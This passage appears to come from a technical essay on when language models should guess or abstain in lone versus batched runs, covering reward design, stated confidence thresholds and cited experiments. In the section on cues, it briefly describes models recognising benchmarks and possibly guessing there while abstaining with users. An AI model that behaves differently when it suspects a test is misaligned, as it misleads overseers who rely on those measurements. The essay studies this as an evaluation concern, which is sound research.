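where L is again the expected loss from a guess in a lone run. At 20% confidence, a guess rate of 0.9 implies that 36% of runs are lone runs, and a rate of 0.3 implies 66%. A model that always guesses implies a share of at most 31%, and one that never guesses implies at least 77%. This *implied share* describes the policy, and it may be quite different from the share in training or in the service.

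An implied share doesn't establish the model's credence, because a guess rate of 0.63 fits both successful pairings, CDT with a credence of 1/11 and EDT with a credence of 1/2. Training on the right mix can therefore produce the best guess rate without settling which of the two credences the model holds, or whether it holds any such credence.

### Adding up rewards or averaging them

A developer can choose the right mix and still train the wrong policy through a small detail of the software. To get the slope right for a batch, the software has to give the group's reward to every attempt and add up the ten resulting adjustments. If it averages them instead, the batch term is ten times too small. Lone runs are unaffected, since the average over one attempt is the same as the sum. In the running example, the slope that training follows becomes

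−0.3 + 0.1(1 − 0.2g)⁹,

which is negative at every guess rate. The model learns to abstain, and the service earns 0 instead of 0.181 per run. CDT with the per-run credence makes the same mistake.

Adding everything up can cause the same problem. Suppose the developer samples ten attempts at every question, scores them separately for half of the questions, and scores them as a group for the other half. Each separately scored attempt amounts to a lone run, so the model trains on ten lone runs for every batch. To represent an even split, the software should average over the separately scored attempts and add up over the group-scored ones.

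PKPO handles this correctly. With ten attempts, k = 1 gives each correct attempt a reward of 1/10, while k = 10 gives every attempt a reward of 1 if at least one is correct. A developer could get the intended mix by using k = 1 for half of the questions and k = 10 for the other half, and subtracting the penalty for separately scored errors on the same scale as the k = 1 rewards.

Takashiro and colleagues' method needs more care when the group size, K, varies between questions. Their formula averages over the attempts and multiplies the result by K, but the attempt-level rewards in their listed algorithm leave out this factor. They note that a fixed scale doesn't change the direction of training, and a developer can compensate for it by adjusting the size of the training steps. That is true if K is the same for every question, but not if some questions use K = 1 and others K = 10.

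Chen and colleagues' first method copies each group's reward to all its members and then averages over the attempts, which makes the batch term k times too small. Their second method lets each attempt belong to several randomly chosen groups and adds up those groups' rewards. An attempt belongs to k groups on average, which restores the missing factor of k. The choice did not matter for their purposes, because they used one value of k at a time.

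Chen and colleagues also divide rewards by their standard deviation, a common step that evens out the scale across questions but can also change the policy. Near the best guess rate in the running example, batch scores vary less than lone-run scores, so this division enlarges the batch term more. The model then ends up always guessing, which earns 0.146, even if the software adds up the batch rewards correctly.

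### Beliefs and penalties that lead to the same policy

A model that often abstains could be acting as if it were alone or as if errors were heavily penalized, and an engineer can't tell which from the abstentions alone. With batches of ten and 20% confidence, each of the following combinations of belief and penalty makes 0.63 the best guess rate.

| Share of lone runs | Penalty for a wrong answer |
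|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.33 |

Observing the model at other confidence levels could help distinguish the two combinations. At 40% confidence, for example, the best guess rate is 0.58 for the first combination and 0.71 for the second. But this test requires a known batch size and selector, and a policy that is exactly optimal at every confidence level. A real model is more likely to have something like a single confidence cut-off, and many combinations of belief and penalty produce the same cut-off.

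How much lone runs matter is also unknown. So far, a right answer has been worth 1 in both kinds of run. Doubling both the gain and the loss in a lone run changes the best policy in the same way as doubling the odds of being alone. The engineer therefore can't distinguish these two explanations from guess rates, even when they are measured at every level of confidence. To infer the model's belief from its behavior, the engineer has to assume something about what the model values.

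### The cost of training for the wrong mix

Reinforcement learning works best on questions that a program can check, such as programming tasks with tests. A perfect selector is also most plausible for those questions. A model trained mainly on them could still be used by people who ask once and can't check the answer. Barakat and colleagues give reasons why single answers still matter in practice, including limits on cost and waiting time and the lack of a reliable checker for some questions.

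The table shows what three policies earn per run in services with different shares of lone runs. The other numbers are the same as in the running example.

| Policy | 5% lone runs | 50% lone runs | 95% lone runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess | 0.82 | 0.15 | −0.53 |
| Guess 63% of the time | 0.68 | 0.18 | −0.32 |
| Never guess | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 63% policy, which suits an even split of lone and parallel runs, loses 0.32 per run when 95% of runs are lone runs. Never guessing would avoid that loss. But if only 5% of runs were lone runs, never guessing would score 0.82 less per run than always guessing, while the 63% policy would score only 0.14 less.

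These losses depend on the penalty as well as the mix. At 95% lone runs, raising the penalty from 1 to 3 increases the 63% policy's loss from 0.32 to 1.27 per run. A developer who is unsure of the mix but knows that errors carry a high penalty therefore has good reason to train for a larger share of lone runs than their best estimate.

### Training on dilemmas between copies

Training might also change how a model reasons about its copies. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment with Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot. The model faced 32 versions of a game against a copy of itself with the same weights and prompt. In the basic version, each copy earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 2 and the other loses 1.

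For each prompt, the software sampled 16 answers, scored each by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. A copy earns more by defecting whatever the others do, so defectors score higher in any mixed group. For example, if 90% of copies cooperate, a cooperator earns about 0.8 and a defector about 1.8. Training ran for 70 steps, by which point the model had settled on defecting. The average payoff fell because copies that all defect earn nothing.

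The change extended beyond the game. When asked in 1,000 samples to name the correct decision theory, the model chose CDT 3.4 times as often as before. On 24 of the 130 attitude questions in DTBench, a decision theory benchmark, its answer changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and on two it changed the other way.

This kind of training treats the other copies' actions as fixed when it evaluates an action, much as causal decision theory (CDT) does. The write-up cites a 2021 proof by Bell and colleagues that a broad class of learning methods can settle only on policies that are stable in this sense. Its new result is that this way of evaluating actions carried over to abstract opinions.

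The experiment shows that the effect is possible, but its write-up doesn't estimate how large the effect would be in ordinary training. The games closely matched a textbook dilemma, and the design made the effect as easy as possible to observe. Newer and stronger models may also start from a different decision theory. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory, a rival to both CDT and EDT, in 100 out of 100 samples.

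Defecting is also an imperfect sign of CDT. In half of the 32 prompts, a lone defector earned 10 instead of 2. With that payoff, two copies earn the most together if exactly one defects, and the best common policy is to cooperate only about 56% of the time. EDT doesn't always favor cooperation either. If a model knew exactly how often it cooperates, it would learn nothing more about its copy from its own choice. Even if it considered every cooperation rate equally likely, EDT would favor defecting under the basic payoffs.

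Parallel attempts differ from these players because they share a payoff. In the basic version of the game, a copy that cooperates loses 1 and gives the other copy 2. If training rewarded both copies for their combined payoff, it would favor cooperation. A commenter on the write-up suggests that AI companies probably do something similar when they train groups of agents to work together.

In the running example, a move toward CDT would do harm only if the model counted runs instead of attempts. The experiment gives no evidence about which Kimi would count.

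### Cues in place of a belief

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to respond to its situation without teaching it to estimate a probability. In the earlier example of a cue, 60% of batch prompts and 10% of lone prompts mention a test suite. Among prompts with this cue, one run in seven is a lone run, so the best policy is to always guess. Among the rest, 69% are lone runs, and the best rate of guessing is 0.21. Using both rates earns about 0.25 per run, compared with 0.181 for a single rate.

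Training on these prompts could produce both rates by teaching the model to associate the words "test suite" with guessing. The model would then act as if it had updated a credence by Bayes' rule, even if nothing inside it represented the number of attempts.

Models sometimes reason explicitly about their situation. The Kimi prompts avoided words such as "prisoner" and "cooperate", and many described other scenarios, such as rival market stalls or two fishing boats, but the model still reliably recognized the dilemma. In one published piece of reasoning from midway through training, it considered whether the prompt was testing how it would reason about a copy, took the wording as an invitation to cooperate, and cooperated. On a benchmark question about decision theory, the untrained model suspected that the question came from a benchmark and tried to work out the expected answer.

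These inferences can be badly wrong. In the same answer, Kimi called itself ChatGPT. The published examples are too few to show how often a model suspects a test or how much the suspicion changes its answers. But if a model recognizes benchmarks, it could learn to guess on them, where errors often carry no penalty, and abstain with users. A guess rate measured on a benchmark would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves in a lone run.

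Whether "credence" is the right word depends partly on how stable the disposition is, since a belief should have similar effects however someone raises the subject. After training, Kimi answered "yes" in 18 of 20 samples when asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a twin, but in none of 20 when asked whether LessWrong, an online forum whose members mostly favor cooperation, recommends irrational behavior in the same dilemma. One commenter argued that such questions don't reveal a single preference, because a model can play many characters and tends to give the answer it predicts the user wants.

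A developer could run a similar check on guessing. If a model guesses more when the prompt mentions a test suite, it should also guess more when the prompt describes automatic checking in other words. It should stop guessing more if the prompt adds that the tests will run only after the user has received the answer. A model that passed many such checks would have something that works like a credence. One that failed would have a habit tied to a phrase, so if the service began to mention test suites in lone runs as well, the model would keep guessing there and lose 0.6 each time.

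## Telling an attempt how its answer will be used

A service could state in the prompt how many attempts it has started, so the attempts wouldn't have to infer this from cues. In the running example, an attempt told that it is alone abstains and scores 0, while ten attempts told that they are in a batch all guess and score 0.89. If single attempts and batches are equally common, the service averages 0.446 per run, compared with 0.181 for the best policy without this information.

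### What ignorance costs

The gap of 0.265 is the average amount the service loses per run because the attempt doesn't know whether it is running alone. The table gives the same calculation for other shares of lone runs, with the rest of the example unchanged.

| Share of lone runs | Attempts know the kind of run | Best blind policy | Cost of ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.848 | 0.818 | 0.030 |
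| 25% | 0.669 | 0.519 | 0.150 |
| 50% | 0.446 | 0.181 | 0.265 |
| 58% | 0.375 | 0.100 | 0.275 |
| 75% | 0.223 | 0.001 | 0.222 |
| 95% | 0.045 | 0 | 0.045 |

An attempt loses little by not knowing whether others are running in parallel when nearly all runs are of one kind, because a policy that suits that kind is then almost good enough. The loss is largest, at 0.275, when about 58% of runs are lone runs.

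A higher penalty makes the information more valuable. With an even split, it is worth the full 0.446 once the penalty is high enough to stop blind attempts from guessing. The information is less valuable when the selector is imperfect, and is worth about 0.17 if the selector accepts 10% of wrong answers.

### Stating a threshold or the number of attempts

The simplest instruction is a confidence threshold. The service tells a lone attempt to answer only if it is more than 50% confident, and tells a batch attempt to answer no matter how unsure it is. Kalai and colleagues suggest wording the batch instruction as "Make your best guess even if you are unsure". The service has already calculated the threshold, so the attempt only has to compare its confidence with it.

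A threshold can also allow for imperfect selectors. If the selector accepts 10% of wrong answers, the service can state a threshold of 9%. If a developer has to read every candidate, and the time spent reading each one is worth a tenth as much as a correct answer, the service can state 10%.

Kalai and colleagues point out that when a test doesn't state its threshold, no model can be best at every threshold unless it is always right, because cautious models do better at high thresholds and bold ones do better at low thresholds. If each question states its threshold, one model can be best at all of them. They call a model that adjusts to the stated threshold *behaviorally calibrated*, and propose checking for this by comparing the model's accuracy and error rates across thresholds. Some human exams already state their penalties for wrong answers in the instructions, as India's JEE has done.

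The service can instead state the number of attempts and how it will choose between them. Each attempt then has to work out whether to guess, but it can also work out whether to vary its answer, which it couldn't do from a threshold alone. Suppose again that there are five possible repairs for the crashing program, each 20% likely to be right. If all ten attempts follow a threshold of zero and submit the first repair on the same list, the batch succeeds only 20% of the time and the service earns 0.10 per run. If the attempts know there are ten of them, each can pick a repair at random, which brings the payoff back to 0.446. If each attempt also knows its own number, they can divide the list between them and always include the right repair, for a payoff of 0.5.

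Either statement can be false, for example if a developer copies a prompt written for batches into a product that runs each question once. If a share e of lone runs mistakenly includes the batch statement, the attempts in those runs guess and the service loses 0.3e per run. It still does better than the best blind policy unless e exceeds 88%. The opposite mistake does more damage, because a batch whose attempts are told they are running alone loses 0.89.

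When the penalty is higher, it takes fewer errors to make the service do worse than if it always abstained. With a penalty of 3, this happens once about 41% of lone runs carry the batch statement.

An attempt that knows the error rate can allow for it. In the running example, an attempt that reads the batch statement should always guess if at most 45% of lone runs also include it. If a developer put the statement on every run to get more answers, it would carry no information. Attempts would then again earn at most 0.181 if they knew this, and 0.146 if they believed the statement.

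### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this with 1,000 four-option factual questions. They first measured each model's confidence with no option to abstain, and rescaled it to match the model's accuracy on other questions. They then asked the questions again with an option to abstain and advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry", but did not state a confidence threshold.

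The table shows how differently models can respond to the same vague instruction. It gives the confidence at which each model was equally likely to answer or abstain. The penalty column is calculated from that confidence using the lone-run rule.

| Model | Questions on which it abstained | Implicit threshold | Penalty that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 77% | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82% | 74% | 2.9 |
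| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 38% | 0.6 |

For a lone run with a penalty of 1, GPT-4o and DeepSeek abstained too often and Gemma too rarely. Kumaran and colleagues left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time. The prompt included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option, which probably made the models abstain more.

In the last stage, the prompt stated a confidence threshold for answering, from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points. The models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but they didn't switch from answering to abstaining at the right confidence. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when the stated threshold was about 46%, although it should have answered at any threshold below 80%. Raising the threshold by 10 points increased the accuracy of the answers it gave by only about one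 percentage point.

GPT-4o's caution would make a batch of attempts less likely to find a right answer. The curve that Kumaran and colleagues fitted to its choices implies that, at 30% confidence and a stated threshold of zero, it would still abstain about 80% of the time. If errors were independent, ten such attempts would find a right answer 46% of the time, compared with 97% if they all guessed. But abstaining in this test meant asking an all-knowing model for help, so it may have looked more attractive than it would in a batch.

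Gemma had the opposite problem and, with the prompt used for GPT-4o, abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. A lone attempt that guessed this often at a 50% threshold would lose 0.6 on almost every question like the one about the crashing program.

Kumaran and colleagues then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%. They used the most effective paraphrase for the main experiment. Gemma responded strongly to the threshold there, although its decisions still depended too little on its own confidence. A developer therefore can't assume that a sentence that works for one model will work for another.

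The models do seem to use confidence when deciding whether to answer. When Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's internal activity to resemble different levels of confidence, its abstention rate ranged from 66.5% at low confidence to 7% at high confidence. But these were older models that answered with a single token and no written reasoning. A current reasoning model may follow a threshold much more closely.

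### Rewarding abstention in training

If a model doesn't respond well to instructions, a developer can try to change its threshold through training. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave a right answer a reward of 1, a wrong answer −1, and "I don't know" a reward r that they varied between experiments. Guessing then has a higher expected reward than abstaining when confidence exceeds (1 + r)/2. The table shows the results for two small models on multiple-choice medical questions, with the threshold for each r added.

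| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to guess | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 38% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

The first row is expected, because even a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time. At a reward of 0.3, Granite stopped answering altogether, which may have been the best it could do. Before training it was right on about 47% of questions, so always answering would have earned −0.06 on average. A model that can't tell which questions it knows would earn more by always abstaining and getting 0.3. Qwen was right more often and kept answering most questions.

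Giving fewer wrong answers doesn't necessarily raise the average score. If abstaining scores 0 and an error scores −1, as in a lone run, Qwen averaged about 0.38 per question after training with a reward of 0.3. It had scored the same before training when the prompt offered "I don't know" as an option. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little.

Reinforcement learning can't strengthen a response that the model never tries. On open-ended mathematics problems, the untrained Granite model abstained only 0.03% of the time. With eight attempts per problem, only about one group in 400 would contain an abstention to reward. After training with a reward of −0.25, the model never abstained.

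Jha and colleagues got around this by first training Granite on medical examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the correct answers. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, it abstained on 39% of the mathematics problems. Its wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, but its right answers also fell, from 46% to 35%. Another version learned to abstain on the questions it had previously got wrong. Raising its reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 increased abstentions from 44% to 96%.

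A model trained with a fixed reward learns one threshold, which has the same drawback as any other blind policy if the service also runs batches. To get the benefit of a stated threshold, a developer would have to vary the penalty between training questions and state the penalty in each prompt.

### Letting the delivery step abstain

The third remedy moves the decision to the delivery step, which already has information about the kind of run. Every attempt submits its best answer and its confidence. In a lone run, the delivery step withholds any answer below 50% confidence. In a batch, it passes all ten answers to the selector. The attempt at the crashing program submits its repair with 20% confidence, so a lone run earns 0 and a batch earns 0.89. The service again earns 0.446, but this time the attempts don't need to be told which kind of run they are in.

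This works only if the stated confidence is reasonably accurate. If every attempt said 60% when its real chance was 20%, the delivery step would pass all the lone guesses and the service would earn 0.146. The arithmetic is the same as for false statements, since in both cases a bad guess reaches a user. The service does better than the best blind policy as long as at most 88% of these lone answers pass the threshold. If the stated confidence is too low, the service withholds answers that users should have received.

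In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) at Meta trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to assess its own solutions to mathematics problems. After each solution, the model wrote a short critique and a confidence between 0 and 1. The reward for the confidence was

1 − (stated confidence − result)²,

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model earns the most on average by stating its true chance of being right. At a true chance of 20%, for example, stating 20% earns 0.84 and stating 60% earns 0.68.

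Tan and colleagues then withheld every solution with a stated confidence below 50%, judging each solution on its own, as in a lone run. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, this cut the share of wrong answers delivered from 39% to 26%, while the share of right ones fell only from 61% to 60%. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the score rose from 0.23 to 0.34. For a model trained only to get the right answer, the same rule raised the score from 0.24 to 0.27.

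Training only for correctness had made the model's confidence less informative on four of the five benchmarks. After the confidence training, the model was still better at accepting its correct solutions than at rejecting its incorrect ones.

One published example shows how guessing and abstaining can be separate steps. In the problem, nine trees had died in a typhoon, and the model had to work out how many more had died than survived without being given the original number of trees. The model gave 9 as a possible answer. In its critique, it wrote that the total was missing and gave its answer a 10% chance of being right. A delivery step with a 50% threshold would have withheld the answer.

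Tan and colleagues also tested a version for batches. They sampled eight solutions, kept the one with the highest confidence, and abstained only if that confidence fell below the threshold. The model trained only for correctness was so overconfident that it almost never abstained under this rule. With the confidence training, abstaining at this stage made the delivered answers noticeably more accurate. Taking the highest of several scores makes overconfidence worse. If each of ten wrong answers independently has a 10% chance of a confidence above the threshold, at least one will pass 65% of the time. A service that relies on stated confidence instead of a checker may therefore need a higher threshold for a batch than for a single run.

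The delivery step can also use how far the attempts agree, which is evidence no single attempt has. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence, agreement and an equal mix of the two, using three open reasoning models and 17 tasks. The table shows how often each measure ranked a right answer above a wrong one, where chance would give 50%.

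| Subject | Confidence, one attempt | Confidence, eight attempts | Agreement, eight attempts | Both, two attempts | Both, eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 71% | 81% | 79% | 84% | 88% |
| Other sciences | 74% | 78% | 76% | 80% | 82% |
| Humanities | 69% | 73% | 71% | 75% | 77% |

Two attempts with both measures did better than eight with only one of them. A service that normally runs one attempt could therefore run a second, at about twice the cost, just to help it decide whether to deliver the first one's answer.

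The delivery step has to compare a probability with a threshold, so a good ranking isn't enough. The developer would need to use questions with known answers to convert the mixed score into a probability. Agreement can also be misleading when attempts share a mistake, as Grok's attempts did on one of the banking tasks.

A developer with access to the model's weights has another option. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that push it toward answering or abstaining, using answerable and unanswerable questions and ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On average, the models leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, even though their internal activity carried information that could help distinguish these from answerable ones.

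A median of 5% of the components tested mattered to whether the models answered or abstained. Those that favored answering acted early, while those that favored abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. Amplifying the components that favored abstaining a thousandfold barely reduced the number of unanswerable questions that the models leaned toward answering.

A small classifier that read the activity of these parts was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the model's own leaning, and it wrongly abstained 2.5 times less often. A delivery step could use a classifier like this instead of asking for a confidence estimate. But the classifier would need separate training to estimate a 20% chance of being right, because that is a different task from detecting that a question has no answer.

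### A guess rate for an attempt that cannot be told

Some attempts will get no statement and have no delivery step to rely on. If such an attempt also has no sensible estimate of the share of lone runs, it can't calculate an expected payoff. It could instead choose the policy whose worst case is best. In the running example, that policy is never to guess, since any guessing has a negative expected payoff in a lone run. But never guessing also gives up everything that guessing would gain in a batch.

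*Minimax regret* is a less cautious rule that picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. A policy's regret is how much less it earns than the attempts would have earned if they had known the kind of run.

In a lone run, the best choice earns 0, so guessing at a rate of g has a regret of 0.6g. In a batch, the best choice is for every attempt to guess, so the regret is

(1 − 0.2g)¹⁰ − 0.8¹⁰.

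The first regret rises with g and the second falls, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. This happens at a guess rate of about 0.46, where the regret is 0.275 in both kinds of run.

Because the two regrets are equal, this policy earns 0.275 less per run than fully informed attempts would, whatever the share of lone runs. No blind policy can guarantee a smaller loss, because when 58% of runs are lone runs, even the best blind policy, a guess rate of 0.46, falls short of fully informed attempts by 0.275 per run. When half of the runs are lone runs, this policy earns 0.171 per run, only 0.01 less than the best blind policy for that share.

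The attempt doesn't need to be told the batch size. If batches could have any number of attempts, the guess rate with the smallest worst-case regret would be 0.48, and the regret would rise only to 0.286. Batches of six or seven attempts are the hardest to allow for, because guessing helps less in much smaller batches, and a guess rate of 0.48 almost ensures success in much larger ones.

The rule still depends on the other numbers. With a penalty of 3 and batches of ten, the rate falls to 0.23. If all ten attempts would give the same answer, it falls to 0.11 in the running example. Even an attempt that knows nothing about its situation needs to know the penalty for an error and how much its answer is likely to overlap with the others.

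The rule can also recommend guesses that look reckless. At 5% confidence, it recommends guessing 29% of the time, although the best policy at that confidence is never to guess if runs are evenly split between lone and parallel. The rule also ignores the share of lone runs, so it does badly when that share is extreme. If 95% of runs are lone runs, guessing 46% of the time loses 0.23 per run, while always abstaining would lose nothing. Even a rough estimate of the share, such as "almost all runs here are lone runs", would be a better guide.
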